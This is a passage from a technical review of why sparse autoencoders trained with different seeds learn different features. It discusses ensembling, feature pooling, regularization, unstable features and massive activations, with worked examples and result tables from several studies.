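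The two toy dictionaries used earlier to explain matching illustrate this. The first run has the decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the second has (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), and each run activates one latent per input. For the input (3, 1), the first run returns 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0) and the second returns 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.4, 1.8). Both have a squared error of 1. Their average, (2.7, 0.9), has a squared error of 0.1. A single dictionary with all six latents gives the same output if (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are both active with a value of 1.5.

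The error fell by 90% although neither run had improved. The combination uses two active latents, while each run used only one. With two active latents, the first run alone could have reconstructed the input perfectly, as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1).

Averaging helps whenever the runs make different errors. For a given input, let b be the squared error of the output averaged over all possible seeds, and let v be the average squared distance of a single run's output from that average. A single run then has an expected error of b + v, and the average of J independent runs has an expected error of

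b + v/J

Gadgil and colleagues use this to justify naive bagging, since the second term goes to zero as J grows. But a lower error for the ensemble doesn't mean that the single runs had stopped at poor solutions. In the earlier example of a plane with three latents, every rotation of the dictionary has the lowest possible error, 0.293. Averaging the outputs of many randomly rotated dictionaries would still cancel the parts of their errors at right angles to the input, reducing the error by more than two-thirds, to about 0.086.

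Their second method, boosting, trains the SAEs one after another. The first learns to reconstruct the activations, each later one learns to reconstruct the remaining error, and the ensemble adds up their outputs. For the input (3, 1), the first toy run leaves the error (0, 1), which a second SAE with a latent in that direction could remove. Boosting should produce fewer near-copies than naive bagging, where every run learns the common features again.

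### Eight SAEs compared with one

Gadgil and colleagues tested both methods with ReLU SAEs on GELU-1L (a one-layer language model), TopK SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia 160M, and JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents and trained on 800 million tokens. They chose settings at which a single SAE explained close to 90% of the variance, then compared ensembles of eight SAEs with one wider SAE that had the same total number of latents.

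To measure stability, each procedure was repeated five times. Each feature in one repetition was scored by its highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other four, and these scores were averaged over the whole dictionary.

| Model and type of SAE | Method | Explained variance | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L, ReLU | Single SAE | 0.875 | 0.705 |
| | Naive bagging | 0.895 | 0.745 |
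| | Boosting | 0.961 | 0.707 |
| | Wider SAE | 0.946 | 0.372 |
| Pythia 160M, TopK | Single SAE | 0.906 | 0.677 |
| | Naive bagging | 0.929 | 0.731 |
| | Boosting | 0.998 | 0.680 |
| | Wider SAE | 0.987 | 0.204 |
| Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU | Single SAE | 0.920 | 0.581 |
| | Naive bagging | 0.974 | 0.633 |
| | Boosting | 0.995 | 0.583 |
| | Wider SAE | 0.948 | 0.268 |

Both ensembles reconstructed better than a single SAE in all three settings. The gain from naive bagging can be used to estimate v, the part of a single run's error that depends on its seed. By the formula above, going from one run to eight should reduce the error by ⅞ of v, which makes v about 18% of a single run's error on GELU-1L, 29% on Pythia and 77% on Gemma. The five single SAEs on Pythia had almost the same total error (32.97 on average, with a margin of 0.08), but they made partly different errors, as the rotated dictionaries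 do in the plane.

Boosting reconstructed better than the wider SAE each time, with the same number of latents and about the same number active, which looks more like optimization failure. However, part of the advantage may come from how the boosted ensemble encodes its input. Each SAE in the sequence receives what the earlier ones missed, so the ensemble can correct its errors over eight steps, while the wider SAE selects all its latents in one. Training a wide SAE from the concatenated boosted dictionary would separate the two effects. If it kept a lower loss than an ordinary wide SAE, ordinary training had missed a better solution.

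There are other signs that the wider SAE on Pythia trained badly. Its mean error over the five runs was 4.39, with a margin of 1.49, so the runs ended with clearly different losses and can't all have reached the best solution. Its sparsity level was also extreme. Gadgil and colleagues matched it to the boosted ensemble of eight SAEs with k = 128 each, which allowed up to 1,024 active latents in a space of only 768 dimensions. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, most latents were already dead at k = 256.

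### More chances to find a match

Gadgil and colleagues conclude that ensembling improves stability, but for naive bagging, the improvement comes from having more SAEs in which to look for matches. Each feature of a single SAE is matched to the most similar feature in four other SAEs, while each feature of an eight-SAE ensemble is matched to the most similar feature in four other ensembles, which contain 32 SAEs. Naive bagging doesn't change how any of these SAEs train, so a single SAE compared with 32 others would have the same expected score as the ensemble.

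The effect can be large for rare features. If a feature has probability p of appearing in any one run, the chance that it appears in at least one of n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, this is 19% for four runs and 81% for 32. Gerasimov and colleagues would call such a feature unstable, but it would usually have a close match in a large enough ensemble. Two large catalogues of features will therefore overlap more than two small ones. This overlap is useful to a researcher who wants a fuller catalogue, but it isn't evidence of better optimization.

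Boosting changes the training, but its scores were within 0.003 of a single SAE's in all three settings, even though its features had a larger pool of possible matches. The first SAE in each boosted ensemble is an ordinary one, so its features should score at least as well as a single SAE's. The later seven must therefore average about the same or slightly less. That is still a fairly good result, because each is trained on the error left by the SAEs before it, which differ between repetitions.

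Both ensembles look much more stable than the wider SAE, but mainly because the wider SAE scored so low. On Pythia it scored 0.204, and random directions would score about 0.17 against a pool of more than 500,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, so most of its latents had probably learned little that recurs across runs. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement on Pythia falls as either the number of latents or k increases, and the wider SAE had far more latents and a much larger k than the single SAE.

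A fairer test would compare all methods with the same number of separately trained dictionaries and the same total amount of training. Eight SAEs trained for 800 million tokens each use 6.4 billion tokens in total. On Pythia, training them took almost 46 hours on one GPU, compared with less than six for a single SAE. The experiments on training length suggest that a single SAE trained for 6.4 billion tokens might well agree more across seeds.

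Concatenation also leaves many near-copies in the dictionary. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), a test from the SAEBench collection, removes the latents most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and measures whether a classifier gets worse at recognizing that class but not the others. Scores fell from 0.264 for a single SAE to 0.016 for naive bagging on Pythia 160M, and from 0.096 to 0.016 on Gemma. If eight latents represent the same feature, the classifier can still use the rest after a few are removed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) advises against using TPP to rank SAEs, partly because scores can fall as an SAE trains, but a drop this large in the expected direction is probably real.

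### Building one dictionary from many runs

The feature-pooling method mentioned earlier removes these copies and keeps the dictionary at its original size. Gerasimov and colleagues go through the decoder vectors of several SAEs in order and add a vector to the pool only if its cosine similarity with every vector already there is below 0.7. They then estimate how often each pooled feature reappears in the source runs and use the 16,384 most frequent ones to initialize a new TopK SAE. They tried up to 96 source runs, but even pools from four or ten runs gave dictionaries made up mostly of features with high reappearance probabilities.

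The pool depends somewhat on the order of the runs. For example, three vectors might lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. If the procedure reaches them in that order, it keeps the first, drops the second because its cosine similarity with the first is 0.77, and keeps the third. If it reaches the middle vector first, it drops both others.

Keeping only the first version of each feature also wastes information. In the earlier model, each run learns a feature's true direction plus an independent error r times as long, so averaging the versions from n runs divides r² by n. With r = 0.6, one version has a cosine of 0.86 with the true direction, and the average of ten has a cosine of 0.98. A pool of averaged vectors would therefore be a better starting point and a more demanding test of whether single runs had missed a better solution.

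Only some of the selected features are stable. In the main GPT-2 experiment, about 52% of a run's features, or roughly 8,500, were stable. Other runs contain mostly the same stable features, so pooling more runs adds few new ones. The procedure fills the remaining places with features that recur only some of the time, so the reappearance probabilities in the selection go down to about 0.3.

Gerasimov and colleagues tuned the new SAE on about 2 million tokens, or roughly 250 steps at their usual batch size. They compared it with SAEs built from two other selections of features in the same pool, one of the least frequent and one chosen at random. An SAE with random starting weights overtook the one built from the least frequent features after the same amount of training. The SAE built from the most frequent features reached nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary trained SAE given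 the same extra tuning.

The paper is inconsistent about how well the random selection performed. In one place, its explained variance falls between those of the other two selections, and in another, it essentially matches the ordinary SAE. The difference matters because most features in a large pool are unstable. A feature that recurs in every run enters the pool once, while features that appear in only one run enter separately. With about 1,600 unstable features per run, 96 runs would contribute at least 30,000 to the pool. If a random selection from that pool did match an ordinary SAE after such brief tuning, very different dictionaries would be about equally good, which would be evidence for multiple optima.

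The most frequent features also did about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE on four SAEBench tests. Sparse probing measures how well a single latent can classify texts, and AutoInterp measures how accurately written explanations predict when latents activate. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether removing a few latents makes a biased classifier fairer. The fourth test is targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Chanin reran such tests on one GPT-2 SAE with different evaluation seeds, and calculated that two single scores must differ by about 3.93 standard deviations to be reliably different. The last column applies that rule to the standard deviations measured on GPT-2.

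| Test | Ordinary SAE | Pooled features | Difference | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 | +0.017 | 0.024 |
| AutoInterp | 0.818 | 0.850 | +0.032 | 0.012 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.269 | 0.258 | −0.011 | 0.016 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.107 | 0.090 | −0.017 | 0.005 |

The differences in sparse probing and SCR are within the noise. The AutoInterp gain is larger than the noise, but it is unsurprising because features that recur in more seeds tend to have better explanations. The drop in TPP also exceeds its noise threshold, but the noise in this test varies a lot between SAEs, and Chanin considers both TPP and SCR unreliable. The noise thresholds come from a different SAE and layer, so they are only a rough guide.

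### Did pooling find a better solution?

No pooled dictionary clearly beat an ordinary SAE of the same size on reconstruction. This favours multiple optima over optimization failure as the explanation, because if optimization were failing, training from a pooled dictionary should lead to a lower loss.

The short tuning weakens this evidence. It lasted roughly 250 steps, compared with about 122,000 for each source SAE. That may be enough for latents from different runs to start working together, but not enough to reach the lowest loss available from that starting point. Part of the measured agreement also comes from selection, because Gerasimov and colleagues chose features that had matches in the source runs. To test whether the method is reproducible, they could split the 96 runs in half, build a pooled SAE from each half, and compare the two after tuning.

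During tuning, some features drift toward lower reappearance probabilities. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can help with reconstruction. But some of the drift may be noise, especially for features whose directions the data barely determine. Tuning the same pooled SAE several times with different data orders would help distinguish useful drift from noise, because useful changes should improve the loss each time.

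Longer tuning would be even more informative. If the pooled SAE trained for another billion tokens and reached a lower loss than ordinary SAEs with the same total training, the ordinary SAEs had missed a better solution. If its loss fell only to the ordinary level while its share of unstable features rose back toward 10%, the objective would seem to favour having some unstable features. If both the loss and the unstable share stayed level, the pooled dictionary would be one of several solutions of similar quality, and more reproducible than those training usually finds.

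Gerasimov and colleagues say that their result concerns pooling and doesn't show that a single training run could be equally stable without drawbacks. Pooling is still attractive for someone who needs a reproducible dictionary, because ten source runs of 1 billion tokens take about as much compute as one run of 10 billion, which still left about 8% of features unstable.

### Training SAEs side by side

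An earlier method tried to make SAEs agree while they were training. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed mutual feature regularization, which trains N SAEs in parallel and adds a penalty for disagreement to their loss:

α × the average over all pairs of (1 − MMCS)

MMCS is the average cosine similarity between each decoder vector in one SAE and its nearest neighbour in the other. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. The method also restarts an SAE from new random weights if too many of its latents are inactive early in training.

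They developed it on synthetic data with 512 true features in 256 dimensions, 36 of them active at a time. In two ordinary TopK SAEs, latents that matched more closely across the runs also tended to be closer to true features, with a correlation of 0.625. But one cluster of rarely active latents matched well across the two SAEs and resembled no true feature. A penalty for disagreement can't distinguish such shared mistakes from correct latents, because both have a close match in the other run.

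The size of this cluster depended on the starting weights. Some runs had about 15 of these features per SAE and others about five, with nothing in between. Runs with the smaller cluster learned features closer to the true ones, and Marks and colleagues could usually identify the worse starts by their inactive latents, often within the first 100 steps. Since the objective was the same in every run, the worse features from some starting weights are a sign of optimization failure. The restarts had already dealt with much of this problem, and adding the penalty to them changed the final reconstruction loss by only 2.4%.

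On GPT-2, they trained five SAEs together, each with 3,072 latents but a different k, and compared them with five trained separately.

| k | Reconstruction loss, trained separately | Reconstruction loss, trained together |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00160 | 0.00132 |
| 12 | 0.00135 | 0.00121 |
| 18 | 0.00122 | 0.00116 |
| 24 | 0.00112 | 0.00114 |
| 30 | 0.00105 | 0.00114 |

The loss fell by 17.5% at k = 6 and rose by almost 9% at k = 30. (The paper gives the first figure as 21.21% because it divides by the new loss rather than the old one.) The SAEs with few active latents may have benefited from directions that the others had learned more easily, while the others may have ended up with directions that suited them less well. The lower losses at small k suggest that the separate runs hadn't reached their best solutions. This is expected after only 2 million tokens, and is weak evidence about SAEs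 trained on hundreds of times as much data. The experiment also doesn't measure agreement between seeds, because each of the five SAEs had a different k and so solved a different problem.

Even with the same k throughout, agreement between SAEs trained this way would be weak evidence about why seeds disagree. The penalty trains the SAEs to agree, which is what the comparison would measure, and each run affects the others during training. In the plane where every rotation is equally good, two SAEs could reduce the penalty to zero by rotating their dictionaries until they match. Their reconstruction error would stay at 0.293 and their agreement would be perfect, but the angle they share would still depend on their seeds, so a pair with different seeds would settle on a different angle.

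A better test would therefore be to train several pairs with the penalty, each from its own random starts, and measure agreement between SAEs from different pairs. If that agreement rose above the level for runs trained without the penalty and the reconstruction error fell, the penalty would have helped training find better solutions. If agreement rose only within pairs, the penalty would have only made the two runs in each pair share an arbitrary choice.

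## The features that stay unstable

Neither longer training nor pooling removed all the unstable features. In the longest GPT-2 runs, about 8% of features reappeared in at most one in twenty of the other runs. These features could be mistakes that better training would correct, or different descriptions of something every run finds.

### What the unstable features respond to

In GPT-2, unstable features tend to respond to spelling, while stable ones more often respond to meaning or grammar. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model explain features of both kinds, based on text that activated them. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the explanations for unstable features and 32.0% of those for stable ones. One unstable feature responds to words that start with "Tro", and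 one stable feature responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy using only the explanations.

Some unstable features respond to odd mixtures, such as words starting with "Whit" or "Wal". A dictionary with too few latents for every rare spelling pattern would have to combine some of them, and which ones it combines could depend on the seed. But a wider dictionary doesn't seem to solve this. On layer 7 of GPT-2, going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut the unstable share from 8.0% to 5.1%, but the number of unstable features rose from about 1,300 to about 3,300.

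Rarity alone doesn't explain why unstable features contribute so little to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues set N random stable features to zero and, separately, 4N random unstable ones. The average stable feature activates about 2.4 times as often as the average unstable one, so the unstable group had about 1.6 times as many total activations as the stable group. Removing the unstable group still lowered explained variance much less and did less damage to GPT-2's next-token predictions.

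### The region that unstable features share

Although individual unstable features rarely recur, Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run. To measure the size of that part, they put the decoder vectors of a run's unstable features in a matrix and computed its effective rank,

exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

where p_i is the ith singular value of the matrix divided by the sum of all of them. If the vectors spread equally over r perpendicular directions, the effective rank is r. If they spread unequally, it is lower. For example, two singular values in the ratio 9 to 1 give an effective rank of 1.38.

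GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. Across the 96 seeds, the effective rank averaged about 498 for unstable features and 621 for equally large samples of stable ones. For features that reappeared in at most 1% of the other runs, it was about 451.

Gerasimov and colleagues then took the main directions of the unstable features in one run and measured how much of another run's unstable features those directions accounted for. They accounted for almost as much as the second run's own main directions did. But subspaces with hundreds of dimensions can overlap a lot by chance. In 768 dimensions, 498 random directions would account for about 65% of any set of vectors. The comparison on GPT-2 doesn't include random subspaces, so it is unclear how much of the overlap is specific to unstable features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this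 problem by reporting every agreement score next to the score of random dictionaries on the same measure.

In a second, more convincing test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier on one run to recognize unstable features from their decoder vectors, then applied it to another run. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7 on both runs. Labelling every feature as unstable would score only about 0.18, since about 10% of features are unstable. The decoder vectors of unstable features must therefore have something in common across seeds.

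We would expect this pattern if each run learned its own set of directions within a shared region, but optimization failure could also produce it. In the traps that Tang and colleagues describe, a latent that wrongly merges three features still lies in the space those features span. Two runs that merged different features would share a subspace without sharing latents, even if there were only one best dictionary.

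### Twenty features in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether low-dimensional structure is enough to make features unstable. They built synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, of which 80 were generic and 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight of these directions, and the TopK SAEs had k = 8.

The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, and these reappeared in nearly every run. The 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched their true directions much less closely. The same difference appeared when Gerasimov and colleagues varied k and the dimension of the shared subspace.

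This favours multiple optima because the two groups of features came from the same training runs. The optimizer, data and training length were good enough for 80 features, so poor training in general can't explain the failure on the other 20. However, two details suggest that the differences between runs were messier than different rotations.

One problem is that a match rate of a quarter is too low for latents that all lie in a plane. As in the earlier plane example, such latents easily pass the 0.7 threshold. Even if ten latents pointed in random directions in the plane, at least one would match any given direction in it about 95% of the time. Most of the latents assigned to the 20 features must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane or been dead.

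The data also contained enough information to find the true directions. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent was active, and added that latent's vector back to the reconstruction error. If the SAE has the other seven features right, the result is close to the true direction of the eighth. They then clustered these results and replaced the unstable decoder vectors with the cluster centres, which brought the dictionary much closer to the true one.

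But when they froze the corrected vectors and retrained the encoder, explained variance did not improve. The correction was partial, so a perfect dictionary might have done better. Still, the result suggests that an ordinary encoder can't make much use of the true directions when 20 of them lie in one plane, which would leave many dictionaries with about the same loss. If so, the similar losses come from the SAE's architecture as well as the data, and a method that solves for each input's coefficients, such as sparse coding, might recover the 20 features. This would be easy to test on these activations.

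Gerasimov and colleagues say their model doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real language model arises this way. The model also differs greatly in scale, since its plane takes up 2 of 32 dimensions, or 6%, while the unstable features of GPT-2 spread over roughly 65% of the activation space. Real unstable features might come from many small subspaces, each with its own ties, but we can't tell from the effective rank of the whole group.

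### A control with an untrained model

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same architecture and settings. Hardly any features were stable, and unstable features outnumbered stable ones over a wide range of matching thresholds. Agreement between seeds on the trained GPT-2 therefore depends on structure the model learned.

The control also helps with the earlier concern that a shared data order inflates agreement. If the shared order alone could produce stable features, the SAEs on the random model should have had many too. The shared order may still have some effect when there is structure to find.

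The random model doesn't show why the trained model's remaining features are unstable. The random model's activations may have no sparse structure, in which case many dictionaries would fit them about equally well. They may also be harder to fit.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

According to some theories, seeds will disagree wherever a concept needs several dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curved shape such as the cycle of weekdays. In "capture", a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace containing the shape and is active at every point on the shape. In "shattering", each latent covers its own part of the shape. In "dilution", many overlapping latents are active at each point and no small group is enough.

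In shattering, the seed determines where the boundaries fall. Capture and dilution can also vary across seeds. In capture, any set of vectors that spans the subspace might work, and dilution allows even more variation because its latents are partly redundant.

Bhalla and colleagues found all three in TopK SAEs trained on 48 synthetic shapes, with capture at an intermediate k and dilution at higher values. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found mostly dilution. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a shape well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade. These experiments show that disagreement between seeds is possible, but they vary the architecture and sparsity level and don't compare seeds.

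Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how many latents such a concept needs. Suppose its activations have length t and fill part of a sphere in m dimensions, but only k latents can be active at a time, with k less than m. Reconstructing every activation to within an error of ε requires at least

C · (t/ε)^((m − k)/k)

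latents, where C doesn't depend on ε. With m = 3 and k = 1, halving the allowed error quadruples this minimum. Once k reaches m, a basis of m vectors is enough.

They also prove that an L1 penalty favours extra latents even when a basis would be enough. Suppose the input is (1, 1) and the loss is half the squared error plus 0.2 times the sum of the latents' values. With the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best values are 0.8 and 0.8, and the loss is 0.36. A third latent along the diagonal could represent the input alone with a value of 1.21, which lowers the loss to 0.26. Adding a latent in any other new direction in the plane would also lower the loss on some inputs, so different seeds could add different directions.

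Even so, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty often agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs. One possible reason is that many latents in a small subspace can pass the 0.7 threshold without being the same features, as in the plane example. Dalili and Mahdavi also point out that their result does not show that TopK training must split a concept this way.

Their own autoencoder replaces single latents with groups, each representing a whole subspace. They prove that, in the idealized case of one concept whose activations cover a sphere evenly, every best solution uses a single group, and that the group's combined encoder and decoder are unique. The subspace is therefore identifiable, but the individual features inside it aren't, because rotating their decoder vectors and adjusting the encoder to match leaves the output unchanged.

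On GPT-2, the method reduced absorption but reconstructed slightly worse than ordinary SAEs. The main comparison averages benchmark scores over three seeds but doesn't test whether the same groups recur across them. If groups recurred much more often than single latents at a similar loss, that would be good evidence that rotation within subspaces causes much of the disagreement.

### Crowded features recur more often

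Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded parts of a dictionary were more stable in their Pythia-70m SAEs. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region should leave more room for rotation. They measured each latent's "neighbour crowding" as the average cosine similarity between its decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. This predicted stability better than any of the five other statistics they tried. A randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time, but it activated more often only 61% of the time.

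Lim and colleagues compared activations and showed that crowded features don't look stable just because the other run has many similar directions to match them with. At k = 64, a stable feature and its match in another seed had a median correlation of 0.90 over the same tokens. For the next most similar latent in that seed, the median was at most 0.03. The correlation between matches was highest in the most crowded tenth of features, at 0.95, and lowest in the most isolated tenth, at 0.87.

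This is strong evidence that stable features are real matches, and it makes it unlikely that most crowded regions are smooth surfaces that each run divides differently. Lim and colleagues also treat it as evidence against shared subspaces, but they compared the activations of stable features only, and Gerasimov and colleagues' claim is about unstable ones. Features can also share a subspace without being crowded, because over a thousand vectors can fit in 450 dimensions with most pairs close to perpendicular.

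Isolated features may also be unstable because their latents have learned little. Latents start in random directions, which have few close neighbours in 512 dimensions, so a latent that has learned little will probably be both isolated and unmatched. The six statistics together predicted stability best at the earliest checkpoint, when few features were stable yet. This would fit a dictionary in which some latents have learned their features and others haven't yet. If that is the main reason for the link between isolation and instability, crowding measures how far a latent's training has progressed, and longer training should improve stability.

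### Important features that rarely recur

If unstable features hardly matter, the most important features should be among the most reproducible. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found the reverse. They removed one latent at a time from the SAE's reconstruction and ranked the latents by how much worse the language model's predictions became. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, the 50 most important features had a match in another seed only 5–11% of the time, compared with 47–63% for the whole dictionary. (The more detailed results put the range at 4–13%.)

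They trace this to massive activations, enormous values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few token positions, often the first. These values are so large that at least 93% of the variance in the five models lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). An SAE can represent PC1 with one latent that points along it. With TopK, it can also use several latents that point mostly in other directions and cancel each other out.

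Let v be the direction of PC1, u a direction perpendicular to it, and av the activation to reconstruct. Two latents can have the decoder vectors

cos θ · v + sin θ · u  and  cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If both latents have the value a/(2 cos θ), their parts along u cancel and the reconstruction is exact. Another run can use a different angle or a different perpendicular direction. At θ = 80°, latents from two runs with perpendicular choices of u have a cosine similarity of only 0.03 in absolute value, even though both runs reconstruct the activation perfectly. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many such exact solutions exist for an activation along PC1 alone, so this is a true case of multiple optima.

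The example also explains why these latents look so important. At θ = 80°, removing both leaves a squared error of a², but removing only one leaves 8.3a², because it no longer cancels the other's component along u. Real SAEs seem to behave similarly. In four of the models, removing only the components of the top 50 latents that lie outside PC1 caused 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latents.

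An L1 penalty should break the tie, since the two latents at 80° need values that add up to 5.8a, while a single latent along PC1 needs only a. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Agreement among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the sparsity level and the reconstruction error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. This is some of the clearest evidence for multiple optima, because agreement rose sharply while the loss hardly changed. Across the whole dictionary, though, agreement rose only from 45.8% to 57.3%.

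Optimization failure probably also plays some part. Delisle and Tan also removed PC1 from the activations, trained SAEs on what was left, and added PC1 back to the output. This raised agreement among the top 50 to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models and lowered the error outside PC1. Most of the improvement remained when they counted PC1 as one of the 64 coefficients. An ordinary SAE could do nearly the same thing by reserving two latents for PC1, one for each sign, so its training seems to have missed a better solution.

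The evidence is mixed. When Delisle and Tan started ordinary SAEs with one latent along PC1, agreement among the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 68%, but the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 also rose, from 14.9% to 16.5%.

### Why the two results on importance differ

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were unimportant, but Delisle and Tan found important features that were unstable. Both groups studied GPT-2, at neighbouring layers, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. Both also removed latents by setting them to zero.

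Part of the difference comes from comparing an average over many features with a few at the extreme. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility across all features, between 0.11 and 0.19 in every model. In GPT-2, agreement was 5.5% for the top 50 features but 60.1% for the top 300, above the 46.6% for the whole dictionary. The latents that jointly represent PC1 make up about 1% of the live latents, so a random sample of features would contain few of them.

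But a large enough sample of unstable features should contain some, and removing them should do obvious damage. The activations that Gerasimov and colleagues used probably weren't dominated by PC1. In Delisle and Tan's data, PC1 accounts for 97% of GPT-2's variance and the SAEs reconstruct it almost exactly, so those SAEs could leave at most about 3% of the variance unexplained. The main SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues left 10.8% unexplained.

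Preprocessing is the most likely reason. Gerasimov and colleagues normalized the activations using the mean and standard deviation of an initial sample. If they scaled each entry separately, they would have shrunk the few entries that hold the massive values. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean but didn't rescale. They also cut their texts into pieces of at most 128 tokens, which makes first tokens, and therefore massive activations, more common. Training SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with and without normalization would show whether this explanation is right.

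The result also depends on how one measures importance. The table shows the share of the top 50 features that recur in another seed under Delisle and Tan's different rankings. Instead of setting a latent to zero, one can replace its value, only on tokens where it is active, with another of its own positive values.

| Model | Setting to zero | Gradient × activation | Replacing active values | Whole dictionary |
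|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 12.5% | 83.0% | 46.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 6.0% | 27.5% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 17.0% | 96.5% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 16.0% | 92.5% | 58.1% |

On GPT-2, the important features are highly reproducible by this alternative measure. On Pythia-1.4B, they still recur less often than the average feature. On Gemma-2-9B, they seem to recur at a normal rate except when ranked by gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change in the latent's value. The claim that important features rarely recur therefore holds only for some models and some definitions of importance.

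Massive activations don't explain most of the disagreement between seeds either. With PC1 removed, agreement across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, and on GPT-2 it fell slightly, from 46.6% to 44.3%.

### Removing matched features in two runs

Li's experiment on vision models, described earlier, compared the effects of removing matched features in two runs. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes in the model's output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Li used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and gave each seed its own data order.

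| Model and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 | 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 | 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 | 2,016 |

Every pair that passed had an encoder cosine and a decoder cosine above 0.7. Between 59% and 89% of the pairs that met this condition passed, so it predicts passing fairly well. None of the 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches, so passing by chance is very unlikely.

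The features that passed with their matches in all four other seeds usually explained more variance than random sets of the same size, though this advantage was inconsistent in the smaller SAEs. The result agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that reproducible features account for most of an SAE's performance.

Li also checked whether several latents in the second SAE could together replace a feature that had no good match. In each of the three settings, a weighted combination of all the second SAE's latents did so for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weakly matched pairs. An unmatched feature therefore usually isn't one that the other run has split among several latents.

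This doesn't rule out rotated features, because a weighted combination can't undo a rotation. Suppose one run has features along the two axes of a plane and another has them along the diagonals, with latents that can be negative. For the input (a, b), removing the first run's horizontal feature subtracts (a, 0). The second run's latents contribute ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) and ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2). If a and b vary equally and independently, the best combination is half of each contribution, which adds up to (a/2, b/2). On average, its squared difference from (a, 0) is half the squared size of (a, 0). That is twice Li's limit, even though the two runs describe the same plane.

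Removing the whole plane would have the same effect in both runs. To test whether real unstable features behave this way, a researcher could identify corresponding groups of them in two SAEs, remove each group's entire contribution and compare the changes in the model's output. Removing random groups of the same size would serve as a control.
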